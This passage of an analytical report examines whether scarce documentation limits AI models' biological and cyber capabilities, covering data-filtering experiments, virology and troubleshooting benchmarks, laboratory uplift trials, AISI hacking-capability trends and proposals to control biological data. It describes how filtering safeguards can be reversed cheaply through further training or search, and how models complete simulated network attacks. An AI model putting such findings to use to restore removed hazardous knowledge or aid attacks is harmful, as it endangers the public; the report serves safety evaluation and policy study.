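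The researchers and Wei probably also measured different things. An exam like WMDP tests separate facts, and the measures based on predicting text are even further from practical work. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the GRAM research, acknowledges that those experiments did not test real tasks. A company worried about misuse cares whether its model can help someone complete a project. Most of that project is ordinary science, which a narrow filter does not remove. A filter could therefore remove a third of a model's specialised facts and hardly change how much the model helps, especially if it can look up the missing facts.

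Researchers and safety teams also judge success differently. Researchers can reasonably call a filter effective if it clearly changes a score. A safety team needs to be confident that a determined person won't get dangerous help, and a reduction of a third doesn't provide that. Wei's "relatively small effects" could even be similar in size to Chen and colleagues' 33% reduction.

The breadth of the removal seems the likeliest of these explanations, because both the published experiments and Wei's account support it. Removing a whole subject leaves a model ignorant of that subject, while removing only the weapons material has a modest effect. If that is right, most of what a model knows about a hazardous field comes from text that few people would call hazardous. Anthropic also raises the possibility that some sensitive abilities depend so much on general knowledge that no method could separate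 the two cleanly.

### Removed text and text that never existed

Filtering leaves different gaps from natural scarcity and in most respects probably exaggerates its effect. A broad filter removes vaccine research, hospital guidance and lecture notes along with the hazardous papers. Nearly all of that related material stays online when hazardous information is secret or rarely documented, so a model trained on the ordinary web is better placed to work out what is missing. Narrow filters are closer to natural scarcity, and they have had smaller effects.

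Filters also aim to remove all text on a subject, whereas some text usually exists when documentation is naturally scarce. The experiment with missing labels suggests that this difference matters a great deal, since models trained on half of the specialised text got most of the benefit of training on all of it. Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish text that got past their filter, but they used a very small model and simple children's stories. A similar series on a technical subject, with one model trained on a tenth of the usual text, another on a hundredth and so on, would show the effect of thin documentation much better than comparing models trained on all of the text with models trained on none.

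The experiments also stop earlier than commercial training. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their models the usual instruction training, and Roland and colleagues say they don't know how later training would affect the separation between subjects. Post-training can teach a model to reason at length and make better use of what it has learned, which might make up for some missing text. It might equally widen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, if the unfiltered model has more knowledge to draw out.

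Filtering experiments may understate the effect of scarcity for knowledge that governments withhold or that nobody has written down. A model can still learn from documents that slip past the filter, and further training on the removed text can restore what it lost. No such documents exist for a technique known only from practice in one laboratory. Its users may also have found it hard to describe. In that case, the text is missing partly because the skill is difficult, and adding a few pages would help less than it does in these experiments.

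The exams used in these experiments, like the filters, cover only published facts. To test a model's knowledge of what nobody has put online, researchers need questions whose answers come directly from people who work in the field.

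## How models do on unpublished and practical laboratory knowledge

The answers to two tests of laboratory troubleshooting come from such people. The questions describe practical problems, typically an experiment that has gone wrong, that a scientist would normally take to a more experienced colleague. If models can learn only what somebody has put online, they should do badly on both tests.

### Two tests built from experience

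The first is the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio says the test's 322 questions cover the fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge that practical virology requires. The questions concern methods that somebody could misuse, but leave out overtly hazardous material.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the format. Virologists who had or were working towards doctorates wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question sets out a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and a score of 30.8% was enough to beat 78% of them. Anthropic notes that these scientists answered questions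 within their own specialities.

Models passed the experts quickly. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 31% in February 2025, o3 at 44% that April and Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November. In April 2026, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model about 54%, and OpenAI reports 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts a programming model that is not among the leaders roughly level with the human experts.

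The scoring rule exaggerates these differences. If a question has five statements and the judgments are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22), which is the average expert's score. O3's 44% corresponds to 85% accuracy per statement, and Astra's 56% to 89%. On these assumptions, Astra leads the average expert by 15 points per statement rather than 34, and leads o3 by about four. Luck can't explain the models' scores, because blind guessing would succeed on only about 3% of five-statement questions.

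OpenAI built the second test, TroubleshootingBench, from laboratory procedures that are not available online. Scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols they had personally used. If they had adapted one from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failure that followed. The test has 52 protocols and 156 questions, and the model has to write a short answer instead of choosing from a list.

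Twelve other experts took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its mark for expert performance. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first reported results from the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that models fell far short of human experts at tasks such as debugging protocols. In July 2026, OpenAI reported 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's score, but the company thought the difference might be noise in a test that no longer separates its best models. Astra scored 48.4% two months later.

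It would be odd for the highest achievable score on a test to be about half marks. Some of the questions that models still get wrong may depend on details that only the person who wrote the protocol knows. If so, the plateau would be a real effect of unwritten knowledge, though flawed questions would produce the same pattern. Refusals also lower the scores.

### Published and unpublished protocols compared

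OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology questions, so it reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The true level of knowledge should lie between the two. OpenAI gives both scores for Astra on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Mark for expert performance | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
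| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version (published protocols) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

ProtocolQA, in the last row, tests whether a model can fix glaring errors introduced into well-known published protocols. It is the only one of the four tests on which Astra stays below the experts' mark even with refusals counted as correct. On the unpublished protocols, Astra is comfortably above the mark. This is surprising because, if missing text were the main obstacle, Astra should do best against the experts on the published protocols.

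Much of the reversal comes from the difference in the experts' scores, which are 54% on published protocols and 36.4% on unpublished ones, presumably because scientists know the common procedures well and find another laboratory's private version harder. These scores also come from only 19 and 12 people, and nobody matched the two sets of questions for difficulty. ProtocolQA may also have flaws, such as questions with more than one defensible answer. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the median expert scored 42% on ProtocolQA, about the same as Astra. The comparison is too rough to show that publication makes no difference, but it also doesn't show that models fail on protocols that aren't online.

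The tacit knowledge test leads to a similar conclusion. OpenAI wrote the test's 60 multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and has never published them. A person could supposedly answer some of them only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and others only by having tried the procedure. Judging by the percentages in the table, Astra declined 16 questions or answered them only in part, and got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%.

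Either Astra worked out answers it had never read, or the information was less obscure than the question writers believed. Experts can say what they have never seen in print, but they can't know whether it appears somewhere in hundreds of millions of documents. Because each question had four options, Astra may also have found some answers by ruling out the wrong options.

SecureBio's World-Class Biology is a harder test of obscure knowledge. Its 96 questions cover subjects that only a handful of specialists know, and the model has to write its answers without the help of multiple-choice options. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5 and higher than any human expert who took the test. An expert in one obscure subject may know little about another, so a model could outscore every expert overall and still do worse than the right specialist on each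 question.

### What high scores leave open

These results are strong evidence that models can answer practical questions whose answers nobody has posted, but much weaker evidence that they have knowledge found only in laboratories. An unpublished protocol can still consist mostly of common knowledge in the field. TroubleshootingBench's writers had to change several steps of any published protocol they used, but the other steps could stay the same. Experiments also tend to fail for familiar reasons, which scientists discuss at length in manuals and forums about harmless work. A model trained on these discussions may recognise a common mistake in a procedure it has never seen.

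Wallace and colleagues offer a little more evidence that models need less specialised text than one might think. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut, on both general tests and biology tests. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it fits the filtering results, in which the first documents on a subject seemed to matter far more than later ones.

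A fair question has to include the details that the answer depends on, so the expert who writes it does part of the problem-solving by choosing those details and describing them in the right vocabulary. A beginner may report only that the cells have died. The model then has to ask good questions before it can give a good answer, and neither test measures how well it does that.

Neither test requires anyone to carry out the remedy, and the answers are unreliable even as advice. If Astra had done as well on the TroubleshootingBench questions it declined as on the rest, it would have scored about 57%, with more than four in ten answers wrong. A beginner might lose a week to each wrong answer, though an experienced scientist would notice many of them.

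Unpublished knowledge includes results as well as know-how, and models do less well on the results. In 2026, OpenAI introduced three tests in which a model must predict the outcomes of real experiments whose data academic or commercial partners had not published. Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional threshold on all three. In one, the model was given about half of the measurements of how small changes affect a well-studied human protein and had to predict the rest. Its predictions scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against a threshold of 0.60.

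This could be an effect of missing documents, since general theory isn't enough to predict how a particular protein will behave. But OpenAI set the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it reports no human scores for comparison. People might do worse than the models, and the scores may be low simply because biology is hard to predict, however much anyone has read.

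### Trials on paper

Uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps a person, which the model's test scores can't show. Some participants get a model, others get only the internet, and researchers compare the results.

The first trials found little evidence of uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed four, in which participants were asked to find information or make plans but did no laboratory work. One, with 9 to 12 students, had no internet-only group. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants or say whether the result was significant. The reviewers also pointed out that Gryphon Scientific had worked on three of the four, so the trials were less independent than they looked.

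The reviewers were right that the evidence was weak, but this also weakens their own conclusion that models offered no meaningful advantage over the internet. A small trial that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that there is none. Their conclusion also applied to models from 2023 and early 2024, and Anthropic's later planning trials with Claude 4 did find an advantage. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models did better on a range of written and computer-based biology tasks than novices with the internet alone, and better than experts.

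The sceptical finding is therefore out of date for written tasks. The reviewers also objected that nobody had linked better access to information with success at the physical stages of a project, and that objection is harder to answer.

In a small trial Anthropic ran in 2024, eight people tried basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without it, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. A trial with eight people and basic protocols can't support much more than a hint, and the strong results without Claude left little room for it to improve performance.

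### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that followed in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, paid for part of it. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

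Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these represented the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocol. They could try each task as often as they liked.

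The model group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Before the researchers assigned the groups, everyone received four hours of training in using such models. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order, so the result is almost no evidence of which group was better.

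Results on individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who had attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The model group also finished this task about six days earlier on average.

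Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a gain of only 1.3, which is less than a gain of 1.4 per task would produce if the tasks were independent.

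The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, more people completed the step in the model group than in the comparison group. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research group's summary for general readers, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend without a significant advantage, which seems fair.

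### What the trial could have detected

The researchers planned the trial expecting a much larger effect and much easier tasks. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed it, so the trial had too few successes to compare the groups.

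Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards how likely their trial had been to detect effects of various sizes. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a significant difference. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as most novices with a model succeeding. But it can't rule out a doubling of the odds, which would matter a great deal to a government worried about rare attacks.

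Other features of the trial limit how far the result applies outside it. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real project would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work, particularly assembling DNA. They also treated the tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one in the next. On the other hand, participants could work only during the sessions and were not allowed to study at home, restrictions that somebody determined to succeed would not face.

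The models in the trial are also out of date. Most were available in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only on the 28th day. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Astra's higher written scores don't show how much it would help in the laboratory, because the trial gives reason to doubt that written scores carry over. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, mainly because of the written tests, but acknowledges that further laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

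Critics disagree about whether written tests understate or overstate the danger. Brent and McKelvey think the tests understate it because they cover too few of the things a project needs. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on a smaller laboratory trial at Los Alamos, argues that most discussion treats uplift as a benchmark score and so misses what matters for both science and security. Both criticisms could be right, since a test may leave out ways a model helps, such as planning and organisation, and also exaggerate how much the model's technical answers are worth to someone who has never handled the equipment.

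### Why good answers produced so few successes

By mid-2025, models were outscoring most virologists on written troubleshooting, but novices who used those models completed a laboratory project no more often than novices who didn't. Scarce documentation might explain this, but most kinds of scarcity don't fit the trial's results well.

Secrecy can't explain the failures, because the tasks are ordinary laboratory procedures that universities and companies carry out every day, and nobody had withheld the instructions. Scarce documentation is also an unlikely explanation, since a great deal of public text describes how to grow cells and assemble DNA. The internet group could read all of it, but more than nine in ten participants in that group failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks.

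Unwritten skill fits the results better. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than a written conversation can. People have recorded this knowledge on video, though little of it is written down. A model that could watch its user work and point out mistakes might pass on more of it, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image.

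The results for individual tasks complicate this explanation. Growing cells was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, far more than the researchers had expected, and it was also the task in which models seemed to help most. Participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for it. Beginners can apparently learn at least some practical skills if they have decent instructions, several weeks and the freedom to make mistakes.

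Assembling DNA caused much more trouble. The researchers had given participants the genetic sequences they needed. The models had to analyse these and recommend the right fragments and materials, and they frequently got both wrong. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. More documents about assembling DNA might not have helped, because the models were making mistakes with information they already had. Such errors should become less common as models get better at careful technical work in general.

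The users contributed to the gap too. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, whereas experts compose the precise questions used in the written tests. Between the second week and the eighth, people using the models lost confidence in them, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

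If users' inexperience is a large part of the problem, trained scientists should get more from the same answers. Some evidence suggests they do. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's suggestions made a common DNA procedure 79 times more efficient. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), human scientists carried out each version and gave the results to the model, which then proposed another. The result covers only one procedure, and OpenAI was reporting on its own product. SecureBio also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, although they still had to make up for its limited judgement.

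Unwritten practical skill is therefore the only kind of scarcity that plausibly explains much of the gap, though models' errors and users' inexperience also contribute. Lacking that skill mostly limits the person doing the lab work. The written tests suggest that it limits the model's advice much less, at least for work that resembles ordinary biology.

None of the trials varied how well documented a task was, so they can't measure how scarce documentation affects a model's usefulness. A better trial would use pairs of equally difficult, harmless procedures, one widely published and the other known only to the laboratory that developed it, and compare how much a model helped with each. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) provides some suitable material for a written version of this trial. Its 149 tasks come from changes that working scientists made to published protocols, which separates what the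 literature contains from what someone had to work out in the laboratory.

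## Search, practice and private data as substitutes for web text

Developers can supplement what a model learns from the public web in pretraining by letting it search for documents while it works, having it practise tasks until it succeeds, or training it on material that was never on the web. The view that scarce text delays competence assumes that the model has only the public web text from pretraining to draw on.

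### Search

A fact usually has to appear many times in training data before a model can recall it, but a model with search can look it up if it can reach a single document containing it. Search therefore helps most with expertise that is public but rare. O'Brien and colleagues' test with biology abstracts suggested that search can also undo the effects of filtering training data.

When governments withhold expertise or nobody has written it down, search can at most give a model related literature to reason from. A user who has private documents can give them to the model, but this doesn't help people who lack them.

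The O'Brien team gave its models the right page, whereas a model working alone has to find the right search terms, choose between pages that disagree, and detect when a page leaves something out. All of this is easier for someone who already knows the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their own field online, and suggests that the same may be true of models. According to the paper, no known study had tested this directly in large models, or had compared models with and without knowledge of a subject on complex real tasks with search available.

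On a long task, small differences in how reliably a model finds and reads rare facts could have a large effect. Suppose a task requires ten such facts and the model finds and correctly reads each one 80% of the time. If the searches are independent, it gets all ten about 11% of the time. At 95% per fact, it gets all ten about 60% of the time. Scarce documentation might therefore still delay a model that never learned the subject, but the delay would shrink as models got better at research, even if nobody published another page.

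### Practice

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. As long as the check reliably shows whether each attempt worked, the model can gain know-how that nobody has written down, and can even rediscover a technique that others keep secret.

Software security suits this method well. In exercises like Amazon's, a simple program can check whether the model has found the hidden string. The developer can run thousands of copies of the practice system at once and reset each one after a failed attempt.

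Laboratory work is poorly suited to training AI through repeated practice. Each attempt takes days and uses up materials, somebody has to measure the result, and a failure may be due to a contaminated sample rather than a bad decision. A million attempts at a ten-minute software exercise would take about a week with 1,000 running at once, while a million three-day laboratory experiments would take about 82 years with 100 running at once.

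Robots could run more experiments at once, but they can't make cells grow faster. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes early efforts to connect models to automated laboratories so that they can generate experimental data and learn from it. GovAI expects this to help sophisticated groups most. Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that repeated real-world testing is unavoidable and that the physical work is hard to automate, though she adds that automation and standard methods might still reduce the need for tacit knowledge. A computer simulation offers a faster check than people or robots, but a model trained on one can learn only what the simulation reproduces accurately.

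Practice depends partly on text, because reading about a subject raises a model's initial success rate. A model learns little from a task it never completes, and if it succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts, its first success will take about 1,000 attempts on average. That many attempts cost little in software but are prohibitively expensive in a laboratory. When a skill is poorly documented, a developer may therefore have to start the model on easier versions of the task or give it credit for partial progress.

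### How fast hacking ability has grown

Some of the clearest evidence on practice comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, covers tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. To estimate how long each task would take a human expert, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

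From these times, AISI calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

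Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. The set had no harder tasks, so AISI could not tell how much more the models could do, or whether a faster trend had begun.

AISI also tests models on two simulated networks, where an attack requires many steps in sequence. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on the first, a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the attack on the second in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI therefore cautions that its results don't show how models would do against real, defended systems, or when they will reach any particular capability threshold.

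Growth in public text can't explain a trend this steep, because people surely didn't write six times as much about hacking each year. AISI said that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Those models had presumably trained on many years of public writing about software security, so plentiful text was evidently not enough to make them skilled. Similarly, Amazon's Nova Premier gained knowledge of security without solving any more practice exercises.

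The timing suggests that practice mattered. The faster trend dates from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through problems at length, largely by practising on tasks with checkable answers. AISI also got better results from the newer version of Mythos Preview than from an earlier one. It doesn't explain what changed between the versions, but the public literature on hacking can hardly have changed much in the meantime. Models also did better when AISI let them use more tokens, which a model can use to try things and correct its mistakes. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that a higher limit would probably help further.

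Models may also have improved at hacking because they grew and became better at reasoning in general. AISI puts the doubling time for ordinary software tasks, measured by the research organisation METR, at 4.2 months, so hacking may have improved along with programming. Both fields have plentiful text and results that a computer can check, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these two advantages. AISI did not compare models that had practised hacking with otherwise identical models that hadn't.

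The most plausible reading is that text gave models the background they needed to start succeeding, and that practice and better reasoning then produced most of the speed of improvement. If so, the AISI trend is a poor guide to how quickly models will improve at laboratory work, where text is plentiful but automatic feedback is not, and an equally poor guide to skills with automatic feedback but hardly any text. Researchers could study such skills safely by building two equally difficult practice systems, one from well-known components and the other from newly invented ones with no public documentation, and comparing how quickly models learned to break into each.

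Some evidence from computer security suggests that a model can succeed without relevant text. A flaw that nobody has found has no documentation, yet AISI reports that people who defend computer systems have seen significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. The model can examine the program and test its guesses, so it doesn't need a description of the flaw.

### Private data

A developer could commission experts to write training material at negligible expense to itself. The WMDP questions were commissioned in the same way and cost roughly $50 each.

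Private data from experts can make up for the scarcity of online documentation and capture relational tacit knowledge, but it cannot capture somatic skill. It is also unlikely to supply weapons secrets, because the people who know them are usually legally bound to keep them secret, and a developer that worries about misuse has little reason to ask.

Journals mostly publish experiments that worked, while companies' laboratory records also cover those that didn't, and a model might learn from both. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises a report by the US National Academies, which found that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The report treated new data as the leading indicator of what biological AI will be able to do. GPT-6 Astra's weak predictions of unpublished experimental results fit that view,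 though OpenAI used the partners' data in those cases to test the model.

Governments also hold a great deal of data. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Biology may be slow to benefit. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes federal biological data as fragmented and ungoverned, and proposes a shared system with several levels of access.

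Training on classified documents would be the most direct way to overcome official secrecy. It would also be the hardest to study, because a government that did it for weapons work would have strong reasons not to publish the results. News that an agency runs a commercial model on a classified network is not evidence of such training, because a model can answer questions about secret documents without having trained on them. A model that did train on them would help only the people allowed to use it, unless somebody stole or leaked it.

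*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled datasets create uncertainty about a model's capabilities that outsiders can't easily resolve. For example, a forecaster who counts public documents on a subject can't tell whether a company has bought a much better collection.

### Biological models trained without viruses

Biological sequence models provide a separate test of the effect of withholding data. They work much like language models, but they train on the letters that represent DNA or proteins instead of words. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes one trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across all known forms of life. For safety, the team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

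Evo 2 was then poor at predicting the DNA of those viruses. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, the probabilities it gave to variants did not correlate with how well the variants worked in laboratory tests, although it did well on human and bacterial proteins. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that when users asked it for such viruses, it produced only random DNA.

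Nobody trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 with the viruses left in, so the size of the effect is unknown. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, training each size with and without viral proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made every model worse at predicting them and barely affected its predictions of other proteins. As in the experiments on text, the gap widened as the models grew.

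The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, by correlating their predictions with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 when training had included them and by 0.071 when it hadn't. The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the improvement (95% interval 13% to 60%) using only greater size and other proteins. This unusually direct measurement suggests that training on related material makes up for only part of what is lost by withholding a subject. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, on which the unfiltered models had been especially good. For most other families, the loss was small or uncertain.

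Narrow filters worked better on protein data than they seem to on text. For a model with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the data. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, over 40 times as much, but increased the damage to viral predictions by only about 60%. One possible reason is that protein databases label each entry with its source organism, so a narrow filter can remove nearly all the proteins it targets, whereas medical facts also appear in articles about other subjects, such as farming.

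The effect was not durable. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of relearning at no more than about $80 of computing time, even for their largest model, excluding the work of finding and preparing the data. They estimate that relearning in the O'Brien team's text models would also cost less than $100 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that training Evo 2 further on the excluded kind of data improved its performance on related tests.

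Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested a single design, which is relatively weak on viral proteins to begin with. They also measured ability with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. But if relearning is this easy, leaving data out of a model stops only people who can't get the data elsewhere.

### Proposals to control biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling access to biological data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The proposal applies that idea through five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and is unrestricted. Higher levels cover data increasingly likely to teach a model how a virus's genes affect properties such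 as how easily it spreads. At the top two levels, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computing system and receive only checked results, not the data.

The rules would apply only to newly created data, and would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. About 1% of biological data would be restricted, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal.

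Controlling new biological data makes economic sense because computing and programming skill are increasingly easy to come by, while producing good data takes money and expertise. Controls could also make it safer to release models openly, because someone who downloaded a filtered model couldn't easily get the data to restore what it lacked. Pannu told Axios that developers who leave out viral data currently have to guess which data matters, with no expert guidance. She thinks legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but not through anonymous downloads.

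The protein results support the proposal in one respect. Maiwald and colleagues found that models mostly needed data from a viral family to predict its proteins well, so withholding that data should limit this ability. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their levels depend on this link. Some models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If models can generalise well from less restricted data, the levels will need revision.

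The main practical objection to data access controls is delay. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a writer at the University of Virginia who admires Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal asks how it would have worked early in that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But officials would first have to recognise the outbreak as significant, and scientists need data most urgently while that is still unclear. Bloomfield and colleagues note that US committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to decide. An exemption would probably have to take effect automatically to be fast enough.

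The controls also can't recall what is already public, and they would work poorly if other countries with major laboratories didn't adopt them. GovAI says that leaving data out of models slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them, and restricting access to the data would probably have the same effect. A proposal from NTI|bio, a biosecurity organisation, would instead control access to the AI tools, with stricter conditions for riskier ones. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary. Unlike data controls, tool controls can cover models trained on old data, but they can't restrain a model whose parameters are already free to download.

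The case for controlling data is strongest for large new sets of laboratory measurements, which are expensive to produce and that no model has yet been trained on. It is much weaker for data that has been public for years. Controls would also do little about what general-purpose chatbots learn from ordinary scientific writing, and Pannu says the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

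## When dangerous capabilities arrive relative to general ones

Company announcements are the nearest thing to a public record of when models have become dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both have capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI has others for cyber operations, and each company says when a new model has reached one or may have. These are the main decisions up to November 2026:

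| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic adds safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI judges the model "Critical" in cybersecurity |
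| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic judges that the model has reached CB-1, the lower of its chemical and biological levels, but not CB-2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic again judges that the model is below CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI judges the model "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry |

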